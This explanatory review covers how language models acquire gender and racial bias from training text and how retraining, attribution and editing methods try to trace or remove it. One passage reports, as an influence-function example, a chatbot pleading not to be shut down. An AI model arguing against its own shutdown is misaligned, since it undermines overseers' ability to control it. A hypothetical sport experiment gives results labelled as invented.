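Thaler and colleagues then had three versions of OLMo 7B write about the same occupations. The base model had only gone through pretraining. The SFT version had also been trained on example answers, and the Instruct version had been trained further on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The researchers used 23 prompts and four randomness settings, with 50 answers for each combination, and collected over 3 million texts from the three models. They kept the texts that contained words for only one gender and calculated the share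 that used female words.

For the base model, these shares correlated strongly with those in Dolma across prompts and settings. Jobs that appeared with women more often in the training text also tended to do so in the model's writing. For the SFT and Instruct versions, the correlation was moderate to low.

The table compares the averages. The distance from an even split is 0 for a job where half of the mentions are female, and 0.25 for one where 25% or 75% are.

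| Source | Change in women's share from Dolma, in points | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | – | 0.25 |
| OLMo base | −8.5 | 0.35 |
| OLMo SFT | +10.5 | 0.21 |
| OLMo Instruct | +27.1 | 0.25 |

Women appeared even less often in the base model's output than in its training text, Dolma. Training on example answers raised their share above Dolma's and brought the model closest to an even split. The Instruct version raised it further, making women the majority in most occupations. On average, it was as far from an even split as Dolma, but mostly in the other direction.

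Post-training changed how often women appeared overall more than it changed which jobs the model associated with men, and stereotypes about particular jobs partly remained. In the Instruct version, women's share rose by 52 points for scientists but only 10 for construction workers and 7 for installation and repair jobs.

Part of the difference between the versions may come from the prompts. The base model can't follow instructions reliably, so it completed openings such as "The plumber enjoys". The other two answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber." Whatever its training, a model may write about women more often when it invents a specific character than when it continues a general sentence. Running the completion prompts on all three versions would have helped separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of training.

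Thaler and colleagues measured who appears in a job, not how the text describes them. If Dolma had 900 sentences about male engineers and 100 about female ones, with "brilliant" in 90 and 10 of them, women would be under-represented, but the word would show no framing bias because it would appear in 10% of the sentences about each group. If there were 500 sentences about each, with "brilliant" in 100 about men and 50 about women, representation would be equal but the framing bias would be large. The correlation in OLMo is therefore evidence that models learn who appears in a job from their training text. To extend it to descriptors, a researcher would have to count them separately for women and men within each occupation, in both Dolma and the models' writing.

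### Does the model exaggerate its training text?

Thaler and colleagues conclude that the base model amplifies the bias in Dolma, meaning that associations are stronger in the model's output than in its training text. Most occupations in Dolma already leaned male, so a lower share of women in the output strengthens most of the associations. In construction jobs, for example, women's share was about 13% in Dolma and 7 points lower in the output.

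A perfect next-word predictor wouldn't amplify anything, so the amplification needs an explanation. One possible explanation is the way developers generate text. Many reduce the randomness by raising each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature below 1, and rescaling. If a model gives "he" 70% and "she" 30%, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to 77% and 23%. Always choosing the likelier word would eliminate "she" altogether. Thaler and colleagues tried both a temperature of 0.7 and the unaltered probabilities, and found that such settings had little practical effect. The settings and the type of prompt explained under 3% of the variation in women's share. But most of that variation was probably between occupations, so one setting could still shift women's share by a few percentage points while explaining less than 3% of the variation.

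The counting method may also have contributed to the result. In Dolma, the researchers counted co-occurrences within sentences, but in the models' writing they classified whole texts and discarded any that mentioned both genders. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every text contains two gendered words, each independently female 30% of the time. Then 9% of texts are all female, 49% are all male and the other 42% are discarded. Women's share of the remaining texts is 9/58, or 16%, although 30% of the original gendered words were female. Real texts are usually about one person, so the true effect must be much smaller, but it is in the same direction as the result.

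"The plumber enjoys" also resembles only some of the sentences in Dolma that mention plumbers. If the sentences it resembles are more often about men than the average sentence about plumbers, a model that reproduced them faithfully would appear to exaggerate the share of men. A fairer test would compare the model's continuations with how similar openings continue in the training text. Without that comparison, the 8.5 points are reasonable evidence that the base model's writing contains fewer women than Dolma, but weak evidence that the model learned a stronger association than the text contained.

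### Other explanations for a match

Text and output could also match because both reflect real differences. Most American nurses are women, so a corpus that mentions female nurses more often than male ones may be accurate. The real difference explains why the text has the pattern and bears on whether the pattern is a bias, but a model trained only on text can learn about that difference only through the text. For most jobs, women were rarer in Dolma than in US employment statistics, and rarer still in the base model's writing, so the model's output was closer to the text than to the statistics.

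No such statistics exist for descriptors like "smart", but one way around this is to compare two texts about the same people. Field and colleagues had 912 matched pairs of people with articles in both English and Spanish. The Spanish articles about African Americans averaged 660 words, compared with 824 for their matches, while the English articles showed no significant difference in length. The subjects had the same careers in both languages, so their achievements alone can't explain the Spanish gap, but the interests of Spanish-speaking readers and editors might.

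Writers also choose what to mention, and not always because of what they believe about the person. *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?* (Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) sorted about 8,600 of the economists' letters into types. Women were 3.5 percentage points less likely than men to get a letter that emphasised ability, and 2.8 points more likely to get one that emphasised hard work. The researchers then ran experiments in which academic economists and online participants chose a letter for a candidate whose gender was randomly assigned. Overall, the people choosing picked the same letters for women and men.

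That could mean that the gap in the real letters came from differences between candidates that the adjustments missed. The researchers prefer another explanation, because the overall result hid two opposite tendencies. Participants with stereotyped or uninformed views about gender were less likely to choose the ability letter for women, and the rest were more likely to. The first tendency was more common among senior, older and male participants, who resemble the people who write most real references. Most participants picked the letter they thought would help the candidate most, but they underestimated how much an ability letter helps a woman. So a referee may call a woman hard-working in order to help her, and a model trained on the letter would learn to associate women with hard work without learning the referee's motive.

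Post-training can also create a match between a model and its pretraining text, or hide one. In OLMo's example answers, 61% of the gendered words near job names were male, so a male lean in a finished model need not come from Dolma. The Instruct version wrote mostly about women, even though male words outnumbered female ones in both the preferred and the rejected answers in its preference data. The preferred answers were more balanced (an average imbalance of 12.8%, against 20.4% for the rejected ones), and Thaler and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid the rejected answers pushed the model towards women. Someone who tested only the Instruct version might have concluded that Dolma's male lean had no effect, even though the base model had reproduced it closely.

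## Is the training text the cause?

Thaler and colleagues found that OLMo's writing linked women to much the same jobs as its training text did, but that match can't show which text was responsible. Finding out requires changing the text and retraining the model.

To test whether the training text causes a bias, a researcher has to change the text and keep everything else the same, including the model's design, the amount of training and any post-training. A researcher who removes a source also has to replace it with other text, or the new model will be trained on less. Two models trained on identical text will still differ, because training starts from random numbers and usually takes the text in random order. The researcher therefore has to train several models on each version of the text to learn how much they vary by chance.

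### Early in pretraining

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* is the largest study of when models acquire their biases. It tested 780 saved versions of models, mainly from the OLMo 2 and Pythia families, on the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet benchmarks. In one pair of sentences, one describes Italy as full of lazy people and the other describes it as full of diligent people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length.

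In the smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, the score rose most sharply during the first 130,000 training steps, or about 7% of pretraining. It then stayed broadly level through the rest of pretraining and post-training. In a separate set of closely spaced early versions, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46% before training to 54% after 5,000 steps and 58% after 20,000 steps, about 1% of the full run.

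Before training, the model scored 57% on pairs about gender and 21% on pairs about religion. It couldn't have learned any stereotypes yet, so these preferences probably come from how the words split into tokens. This makes 50% an unreliable baseline for the absence of learned bias, and the change in a score during training is more informative than its level. After 20,000 steps, the score for religion had risen from 21% to 41%, a shift toward stereotypes, although 41% on its own would look like a preference against them.

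The researchers suggest that models pick up stereotypes from co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear near each other. To test this, they measured how strongly words go together in samples of each model's own training text:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

Here u is the word for the group, v is the descriptor, and P(u, v) reflects how often they appear within 40 words of each other. If "lazy" appears near "Italy" twice as often as chance predicts, its PMI is 1. If "diligent" appears near "Italy" half as often as chance predicts, its PMI is −1. The PMI for "lazy" is then higher by 2, which is in line with the stereotype.

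In the untrained models, this difference had no positive correlation with their preferences. From step 2,000 onwards, both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B tended to prefer the stereotype more on items where the text favoured it more, even after adjustments for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation lasted through OLMo's post-training.

This is better evidence than a match between two averages, because it compares items within one model and the link appears only once training starts. But it is still a correlation. A passage that mentions Italy and laziness together may have been written to mock the stereotype. With about 2,000 items, even a correlation of 0.05 would be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that co-occurrence is the main influence.

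### Patching a model before and after post-training

The same researchers used activation patching to find out whether post-training replaces what a model learned in pretraining. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it reads. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on both sentences and record its activations and its preference for the stereotyped one.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the word for the group, which weakens the preference.
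3. Repeat the noisy run with one of the original activations restored, and measure how much of the preference returns.

The result is the share of the lost preference that the restored activation recovers:

share recovered = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

For gender in OLMo 2 1B, adding noise reduced the preference for the stereotyped word from 0.241 to 0.145, measured as a difference in average log-probability. Restoring one activation at the group word brought it back to about 0.212, recovering 70% of the loss. The noise removed only 40% of the original preference, so either it left some trace of the group or the model partly preferred the stereotyped word whoever the sentence was about, perhaps because that word is more common.

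For OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, the researchers then restored activations in the pretrained model using those from the post-trained version, and vice versa. At the group word in the first layer, the other version's activations worked as well as the model's own. The share recovered differed by at most 0.024, which chance could explain.

Post-training had evidently left the internal association in place, which isn't very surprising, since it had barely changed the models' weights. The typical similarity between the weights before and after was between 0.987 and 0.9999, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. But a model's descriptions can change even when the association is stable. Thaler and colleagues found that post-training turned an older OLMo model's writing from mostly male to mostly female.

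### Same text with different seeds, and different text

Ten versions of Pythia 410M differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training text. Another 25 models, from the DataDecide collection, share a design and were each trained on 100 billion tokens, but differ in the mix of text sources and how they were filtered. Comparing the two sets gives a rough idea of how much the training text matters beyond chance.

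| What varied | Benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (10 models) | CrowS-Pairs | 48.8% | 52.8% | 1.21 points |
| Seed (10 models) | StereoSet | 56.6% | 59.5% | 0.84 points |
| Data recipe (25 models) | CrowS-Pairs | 52.0% | 59.8% | 1.77 points |
| Data recipe (25 models) | StereoSet | 59.4% | 63.7% | 1.14 points |

If seeds matter as much for the DataDecide models as for Pythia, they account for about half of the variance between recipes. This estimate is rough because the Pythia models are smaller and come from a different family.

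Reddit is an obvious possible source of bias. Removing it from Dolma moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks. But the race scores moved in opposite directions on the two benchmarks, so it is unclear whether removing Reddit reduced racial bias. The overall scores hardly changed, rising by 0.12 points on CrowS-Pairs and falling by 0.57 on StereoSet.

The benchmarks may disagree because they contain different stereotypes about race, and Reddit could strengthen some and weaken others. Chance is at least as good an explanation. Each recipe was used to train only one model and, going by the Pythia figures, two models trained on the same text would typically differ by about 1.7 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.2 on StereoSet. Even the agreement on gender is weak evidence, because if Reddit had no effect and the benchmarks were independent, both scores would still move towards 50% about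 a quarter of the time.

Another result looks like noise. The CrowS-Pairs score for physical appearance rose when the researchers removed Reddit, computer code, code and mathematics together, or a set of instruction examples called Flan from the training text. It is hard to see why removing such different sources would always have the same effect. The researchers compared all four resulting models with the same model trained on the full text, so one unusually low score for that model would explain all four increases. This category has only 72 pairs, and its score varied by 19 points between seeds.

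Filtering produced a much larger change. When the developers kept only about 3% of a web collection, chosen by a classifier that scores educational value, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2% to 52.0%, about four times the typical difference between two seeds. The fall on StereoSet, from 61.9% to 60.0%, is less clear. The CrowS-Pairs result is fairly good evidence that the choice of text can change a model's bias, although it stands out partly because it is the most extreme of many comparisons. It doesn't show which feature of the text was responsible, because the filter changed the topics, style and sources at once.

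### Wikipedia against the open web

In an earlier experiment, Ali, Panda and colleagues (*Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, 2024) compared two very different sources of training text, Wikipedia and web pages from Common Crawl. They used BERT, a model that fills in missing words, in four sizes from 11 to 110 million parameters. They trained each size on Wikipedia, on the web pages and on both, which gave 12 models, each with 8,000 training steps.

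The researchers had the models complete sentences such as "Muslim people are" for some 50 groups and used a classifier to score how negative the completions were. Models trained on web pages gave the most negative ones, often using words such as "stupid" and "insane". Models trained on Wikipedia tended to use words such as "wrong" and "injured". For nearly every group, training sentences that mentioned it were also more negative in Common Crawl, a collection of web pages.

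But a source that reduces one bias may increase another. Gender stereotypes about jobs grew slightly with model size in models trained on Wikipedia, and seemed to shrink in those trained on web pages from Common Crawl. Part of the reason may be that "professor" appeared with male pronouns significantly more often in Wikipedia than in Common Crawl. However, "nurse" appeared with female pronouns more often in Common Crawl, so neither source was more stereotyped for every job.

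Ali and colleagues had only one model for each combination of size and training text, so they couldn't measure the effect of chance. Their models were also small and briefly trained. Still, the difference in negative completions was large and matched the training text, so it is some of the better evidence that different sources produce different biases.

These experiments measured only single words and sentences about groups or jobs, so none of them tested how a model describes an individual. The DataDecide models are public, so researchers could run a name-swap test on all 25 without training anything. Models of that size write poor reports, but researchers could give them the same facts under different names and compare the models' probabilities for "smart" and "explosive".

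### Estimating the influence of a document

Training data attribution methods estimate which training texts are responsible for an output. The best-known are influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if one document had been missing from training. They avoid retraining the model once for every document, which would take far too much computation.

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model called a quarterback "explosive". The first step is to calculate the gradient of the loss for that output, which gives the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make the word more likely. The second is to calculate the same thing for a training document. If the two directions agree, training on the document also made "explosive" more likely. The full formula is

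influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where z is the document, z′ is the output, L is the loss and ∇ denotes the gradient. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. It is needed because the same push moves parameters further where the loss is flat than where it is steep.

A model with a single parameter shows how accurate the estimate can be. Suppose it predicts how often profiles contain "smart" by taking the average over 100 profiles, six of which contain the word. Removing one of those six and recalculating lowers the average from 6% to 5/99, or 5.05%, a fall of 0.95 percentage points. The influence function estimates the fall as (1 − 0.06)/100, or 0.94 percentage points, without recalculating the average.

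The formula is much harder to apply to language models. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens, and H is far too large to compute exactly. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, developed an approximation that works for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They warn that influence functions have been poor at predicting the results of actually retraining neural networks.

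One example was a chatbot's plea not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts only shared words with the plea, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks his crew to stay. The researchers also found that influence was spread over many texts.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

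In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) used influence functions to trace a bias to particular documents, then retrained the embeddings to check the result. Word embeddings, an older and simpler technology than language models, represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers measured whether words for science were closer to male words, and words for the arts closer to female ones.

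"Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings" estimated how removing each document would change the bias of word embeddings trained on two collections, Simple English Wikipedia and 20 years of *The New York Times*. Removing one document has too small an effect to detect, so the researchers tested the estimates by removing sets of documents and training new embeddings several times with different seeds. The estimates explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the actual changes. Removing documents chosen using the estimates changed the bias significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for documents chosen at random.

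Removing ten documents from Wikipedia cut the bias score by 40%, while removing ten chosen by a simpler method based on counting co-occurrences cut it by only 4%. In the newspaper, the articles that most increased the bias included obituaries of male scientists, and those that most reduced it included interviews with female doctors. Some influential articles contained only synonyms of the listed science or arts words, so a search for those words would have missed them.

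These effects are large partly because the bias score averages over short lists of words, and a few documents can greatly change the numbers for a rare word. Many of the most influential documents were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. Brunet and colleagues point out that this helps explain how removing 0.07% of the newspaper's articles could reverse the score. Ethayarajh et al. (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, also proved that this kind of score systematically overestimates bias.

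Even so, this is direct causal evidence, because the researchers changed the text and the bias changed as predicted. But the evidence concerns associations between words, and a language model describing a person can combine what it has read in many more ways.

### Do "influential" texts have the relevant property?

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on language models, using grammar and facts instead of bias. They removed every training sentence they could find with a given property, retrained the model and looked for test items that only the original model got right. For those items, the original model had probably learned from the removed sentences. The researchers then tested whether influence functions would identify those sentences. Their models resembled GPT-2 and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

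To isolate the property, they ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct answer than a wrong one. For a grammatical pattern such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the same pattern in the model trained on the most text. For matching "himself" or "herself" to the right person, the figure in that model was at most 30%, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. Models trained on less text did significantly better on this pattern. For facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of, the figure was at most 35%.

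Many of the other sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, though, most of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects. A search for the origin of "explosive" in a profile of a Black quarterback might likewise return texts that only mention quarterbacks. Ranking texts by how much more they favour "explosive" than "smart" should help, but Sindlinger and colleagues got mixed results with the same kind of contrast.

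A bias may often have no single source in the training text. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* studied arbitrary preferences, not social bias. The researchers searched the model's fine-tuning examples, but not its pretraining text, for the source of 1,590 such preferences. They could trace only a small fraction to one example. In one clear case, the model always named the monarch when asked for a random butterfly, and a fine-tuning example gave that answer to such a request. A tendency to call some players smart and others athletic probably depends even less on any one document.

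### The missing experiment for sport

No published study appears to have trained matched models with and without sports commentary and compared how they describe players. A researcher could test this by training versions of a model that differ only in the commentary in their training text, then giving each the same name-swap test with invented quarterbacks. Invented quarterbacks would work better than real ones because removing commentary also removes facts about real players.

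The table gives four useful versions, with invented results. The gap is how much more often the model mentions judgement for white-associated names than for Black-associated names.

| Commentary in the training text | Gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Original | 9 |
| Replaced with transcripts on other subjects | 7 |
| Balanced, with each descriptor equally common for both groups | 5 |
| Reversed, with the groups' descriptors exchanged | 2 |

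Here the original commentary adds 2 points to a gap that comes mostly from other text. Balancing the commentary reduces the gap more than removing it does, because balanced commentary also counteracts what the model learned elsewhere. The steady fall in the gap from the original to the reversed version would be strong evidence that the commentary affects it, since the pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

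The researcher could balance the text by swapping names between passages about players in the same position, which preserves real differences between positions. This is a form of counterfactual data augmentation. The replacement transcripts should also be live speech, perhaps from cookery or weather programmes, so that the models don't differ in how much spoken language they were trained on.

The number of training runs depends on how much the gap varies between seeds. If its standard deviation is 2 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect requires

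k = 2 × 2² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 2² ≈ 16

runs of each version. A 4-point effect would need only about four. Generating more reports from each model can't replace these runs, because every report from one model shares the same accidents of training.

The experiment would be affordable on small models, but it would exaggerate the role of commentary, which would make up a larger share of their training text. Suppose the 1,455 football broadcasts that Merullo and colleagues collected contain 20,000 words each, or about 40 million tokens in total. That would be 0.7% of a training text of 5.6 billion tokens, but only about 0.001% of Dolma. A researcher could vary the share of commentary to see how quickly its effect fades as that share shrinks.

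Commentary could contribute to the bias even if removing it made no difference. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported particular facts, the retrained models still gave correct answers for more than half of the facts the original models had learned. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses or come from sentences the filter missed, but models can also learn from indirect evidence. A model could learn the same stereotype from newspapers, forums and draft profiles, even without commentary. To check this, the researcher could remove those sources too, first separately and then together with the commentary. If the gap shrank only when all of them were gone, each source would be enough to sustain the bias by itself.

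## Can training or editing a model remove the bias?

Developers have reduced some measured biases by changing a model's pretraining text, training the model further or editing its internal numbers. No published study appears to show that any of these methods removes a framing bias. Most of the tests use stereotyped sentences or yes-or-no decisions. In the few where a model writes about people, the researchers either didn't count descriptors or didn't compare groups.

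### Swapping the groups in the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each training sentence that mentions a group, with the group terms swapped. If the text contains "He reads the game well and his teammates trust him," the developer adds "She reads the game well and her teammates trust her." If "reads the game" appeared with male words 80 times and with female words 20 times, it now appears 100 times with each. The same happens to every other descriptor, including ones the developer did not think to list.

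In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested this by training small models from scratch. BabyLMs learn from text that includes speech to children, subtitles and Wikipedia. It totals about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has heard. One training run took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for a standard BERT model.

Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term made the training text about 59% larger. This changed the balance between the genders, but it also made the text more repetitive. The researchers therefore trained a control model on text with the same number of random sentences duplicated. Both models did somewhat worse on tests of grammar and general knowledge, though the model trained on swapped sentences nearly caught up after longer training. Swapping clearly reduced the bias score, while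 duplication reduced it only slightly.

The control matters because more capable models tend to have higher bias scores (the correlation was 0.83 across nine BabyLMs), so anything that slows learning might seem to reduce bias. In the control, the same loss of performance without the swaps reduced bias much less. Swapping also gave similar results across four random seeds.

In another version, a separate language model rewrote references to race and gender at random. This reduced bias more than simple swapping did and slightly improved performance, perhaps because the rewritten text was more varied.

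The bias score was an average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores, so the study doesn't show whether swapping changes how a model describes a person. Swapping may also work less well once a model has finished pretraining. In *BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning an existing GPT-2 model on swapped text only lowered its StereoSet gender score from 65.6% to 63.3%, where 50% means no preference.

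### Why race is harder to swap

A program can swap most gendered words in English with a short list, although it has to work out whether "her" should become "him" or "his". In the BabyLM text, gendered terms make up about 3.1% of the words, but terms for Black, white and Asian people make up only about 0.1%. Writers also often leave a white person's race unstated, as Field and colleagues found on Wikipedia, so a program that swapped "Black" and "white" would miss most descriptions of white people.

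Commentary about a real player is harder still. A commentator who says "Williams explodes through the gap for 40 yards" doesn't mention race, so the developer would have to change the name. Using another real player's name would credit him with a run he never made. An invented name avoids that, but the model would still learn the original description of Williams, and details such as his team, college and brother might still identify him.

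Some swaps of race or gender terms turn true statements into false ones. "The club's first Black quarterback" becomes "the club's first white quarterback", and the winning time in a women's sprint becomes an implausibly slow winning time for men. Trhlik and colleagues tested grammar and basic knowledge of how the world works, so they would not have detected a loss of historical or sporting facts.

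### Filtering documents

Developers can also delete toxic text from the training data. Trhlik and colleagues labelled 3.39% of the BabyLM sentences as toxic or hateful and trained a model without them. Its bias score fell significantly and its performance fell slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance as much but reduced bias less, so the content of the deleted sentences mattered. The researchers also had Llama 3.3 rewrite the toxic sentences instead. This slightly improved performance, but bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting introduced Llama's own biases.

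A toxicity filter would probably do little about framing bias, because it would keep both "a student of the game" and "a freak athlete". More selective filters have other drawbacks. Brunet and colleagues found that the newspaper articles most responsible for gender bias in word embeddings included obituaries of male scientists, so deleting those articles would also delete facts about science. The educational filter that lowered the CrowS-Pairs score in the DataDecide models discarded about 97% of the web text.

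### Fine-tuning and preference training

Post-training can greatly change the gender balance of the characters a model writes about. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four versions of OLMo 3 7B write short narratives about fictional workers in 15 occupations. They used the base model and the versions after training on example answers, on preferences and on tasks that a program can check. When the prompt didn't state a gender, the odds of a female character in the three later versions were, in that order, 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those in the base model. If the base model had made half its characters women, the final version would have made about 76% of them women.

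The model still had stereotypes about particular occupations. The example answers don't easily explain the shift towards women either, because they contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly associated the 15 occupations with men.

When the prompt did state a gender, post-training made the narratives about men 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations more varied in content than the base model's. For women, the increase was 0.27 after training on example answers and not significant after the later stages. The portraits of women may therefore have ended up more alike than those of men. This measure is closer to framing bias than a count of male and female characters, but it doesn't show which qualities the model gave to either group. The base model also received a differently worded prompt, which could explain part of the change.

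*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared five sequences of post-training and found that most social bias scores hardly depended on the sequence. The sequences differed most clearly in decisions where the prompt stated a person's demographic group, and training on example answers generally changed those decisions the most.

Post-training changes overt answers more than covert associations, probably in part because raters in preference training judge one pair of answers at a time. They will usually reject an answer that insults a group. But a rater who reads a single profile of a quarterback can't tell whether "freak athlete" is part of a pattern, so they have no reason to penalise it.

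Models may also learn to respond more carefully when a prompt names a group. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, human respondents in Germany felt more distant from people from predominantly Muslim countries, but some models rated Syrians more favourably than Poles or Ukrainians. These reversals were strongest in post-trained models, but less explicit tests still found negative biases. The paper also cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which further preference training reduced explicit but not implicit bias.

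### When training makes an association stronger

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. Biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1% on explicit prompts, which asked whether the model agreed with statements linking "black" with negative traits, guilt or weapons. But stereotyped pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4% on implicit prompts, which asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Random pairing would give 50%.

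Tests on the smaller Llama 3 8B suggested an explanation for the increase in bias. After post-training, the model tended to represent "black" and "white" in these prompts as colours, so whatever it had learned about avoiding racial bias may not have applied. When the researchers replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the 70B model's stereotyped pairings fell to 38.5%. The increase is therefore weak evidence about bias in profiles, which usually contain a name and rarely the words "black" and "white".

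The researchers then fine-tuned the 8B model on 431 examples that treated the two words as races. Training only the first 20 of its 32 layers cut stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 42.3%, and biased answers on BBQ from 46.5% to 26.4%. But the share of responses without a clear answer rose from 0.7% to 3.7%. Training all the layers raised it to 16.8%, and some of those responses were to questions whose prompt gave enough information to answer.

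Preference training can also add bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) started with a model that signed its answers equally often with names from two groups, so any later imbalance had to come from the preference data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, gave the model the data's bias in every setting tested. Adjusting the training loss for the biased feature removed most of the bias. Developers have to identify the feature before they can make this adjustment, and a name at the end of an answer is easier to spot than a tendency to praise some people's speed.

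### Training a model to balance its descriptors

Mahesh (2025), in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, tried to get Llama 3.1 8B to complete openings such as "The engineer was" with at least one agentic and one communal word, as in "confident and caring". Fine-tuning on 750 balanced examples produced both kinds of word in 99.87% of sentences, while DPO on 750 pairs, each with a balanced and an unbalanced sentence, did so in about 4.5%.

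Mahesh concludes that preference training can't teach a model that it must include both kinds of word, because preferences only rank one sentence above another. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the DPO runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the fine-tuning runs. The fine-tuning examples also came from 18 templates filled with words from the same two lists he used to score the results, which made the task much easier than writing a balanced reference.

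The sentences were about occupations and didn't compare men with women. A model could include both kinds of descriptor every time and still call men "decisive and helpful" and women "confident and nurturing". Requiring both could also lead a model to call every candidate ambitious and caring, so employers would learn little about any of them and some of the praise would be untrue.

### Changing the weights with BiasEdit

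BiasEdit changes a small part of a trained model's weights. It uses sentence sets like the StereoSet item that offers "soft", "determined" and "fish" as words to complete a comparison of girls and boys. A small editor network receives the gradient for a batch of such sentences and calculates a change to the weights in a few of the model's layers. The developers train this editor to minimise

loss = KL(P_s ‖ P_a) + KL(P_a ‖ P_s) + λ KL(P_n,before ‖ P_n,after)

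Here P_s, P_a and P_n are the model's probabilities for the stereotyped, counter-stereotyped and nonsensical sentences. The first two terms bring the probabilities of "soft" and "determined" closer together. The last term, weighted by λ, penalizes changes to the probability of "fish".

The table gives the results for gender on StereoSet. The language score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one.

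| Model | Stereotype score before | Stereotype score after | Change in language score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6% | 49.4% | −8.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3% | 48.6% | −4.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2% | 46.2% | −8.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3% | 49.2% | −13.4 |

The stereotype scores moved close to 50%, but language ability fell more than the paper's phrase "little to no impact" suggests. Llama's language score dropped from 95.8% to 82.4%, which means it ranked nonsense above meaningful text about four times as often as before. The losses were smaller on three general benchmarks. Llama lost 4.8 points on reading comprehension, and every other loss was under 2 points.

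A test with synonyms raises more doubt about the benefit. When Xu and colleagues replaced the descriptors with words of similar meaning, the unedited Llama's gender score fell from 72.3% to 45.4%. Mistral's score moved away from 50% after editing, from 48.2% to 58.2%. The measured bias evidently depends heavily on the exact words. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested BiasEdit only on sentences, not on longer text.

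### Finding where a stereotype is

Editing could remove a stereotype more precisely if the stereotype had a specific location in the model. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) trained classifiers to tell stereotyped sentences from counter-stereotyped ones using a model's activations. The classifiers were right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 Small and 80% for Llama 3.2 1B. Switching off about 5% of the examined neurons reduced their accuracy to chance.

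Yet switching off the most important neurons hardly changed which sentences the models preferred. The average StereoSet score fell from 55.97% to 55.85% for GPT-2 and from 58.22% to 57.68% for Llama. D'Souza suggests the same information reaches the output by many routes. In GPT-2, a classifier could tell the sentences apart 73% of the time from the initial word representations, before any layer had processed them.

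In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues found a similar mismatch in three larger models. Classifiers detected stereotypes best in the middle layers, while the influence on the answer peaked at the final layer. The two peaks were separated by 36% to 53% of the model's depth.

The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features, and switched off stereotype-related features one at a time. In one set of features for Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a feature reduced bias about 62% of the time and increased it in most other cases. For stereotypes about disability, bias in that set increased on average. Between 6% and 18% of features had similar effects across languages, but none had similar effects across social categories. On this evidence, developers can't assume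 that removing a feature labelled "gender" or "disability" will make a model less biased.

### Removing race and gender from the activations

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed information about groups from models, rather than stereotypes about those groups. They gave models real CVs under names associated with different groups and asked whether to interview each candidate. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, even though the prompts also warned against discrimination. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, so the bias the researchers removed was mostly an overcorrection.

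Their method finds a direction in the model's activations that separates the two groups, then moves every candidate to the midpoint. For an activation v, it calculates

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. Suppose texts about white candidates average 4 along the race direction and texts about Black candidates average 2. The midpoint is 3. A candidate at 3.8 moves down by 0.8 and one at 2.1 moves up by 0.9, so both end at 3. The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers did this for race and gender in every layer and for every token.

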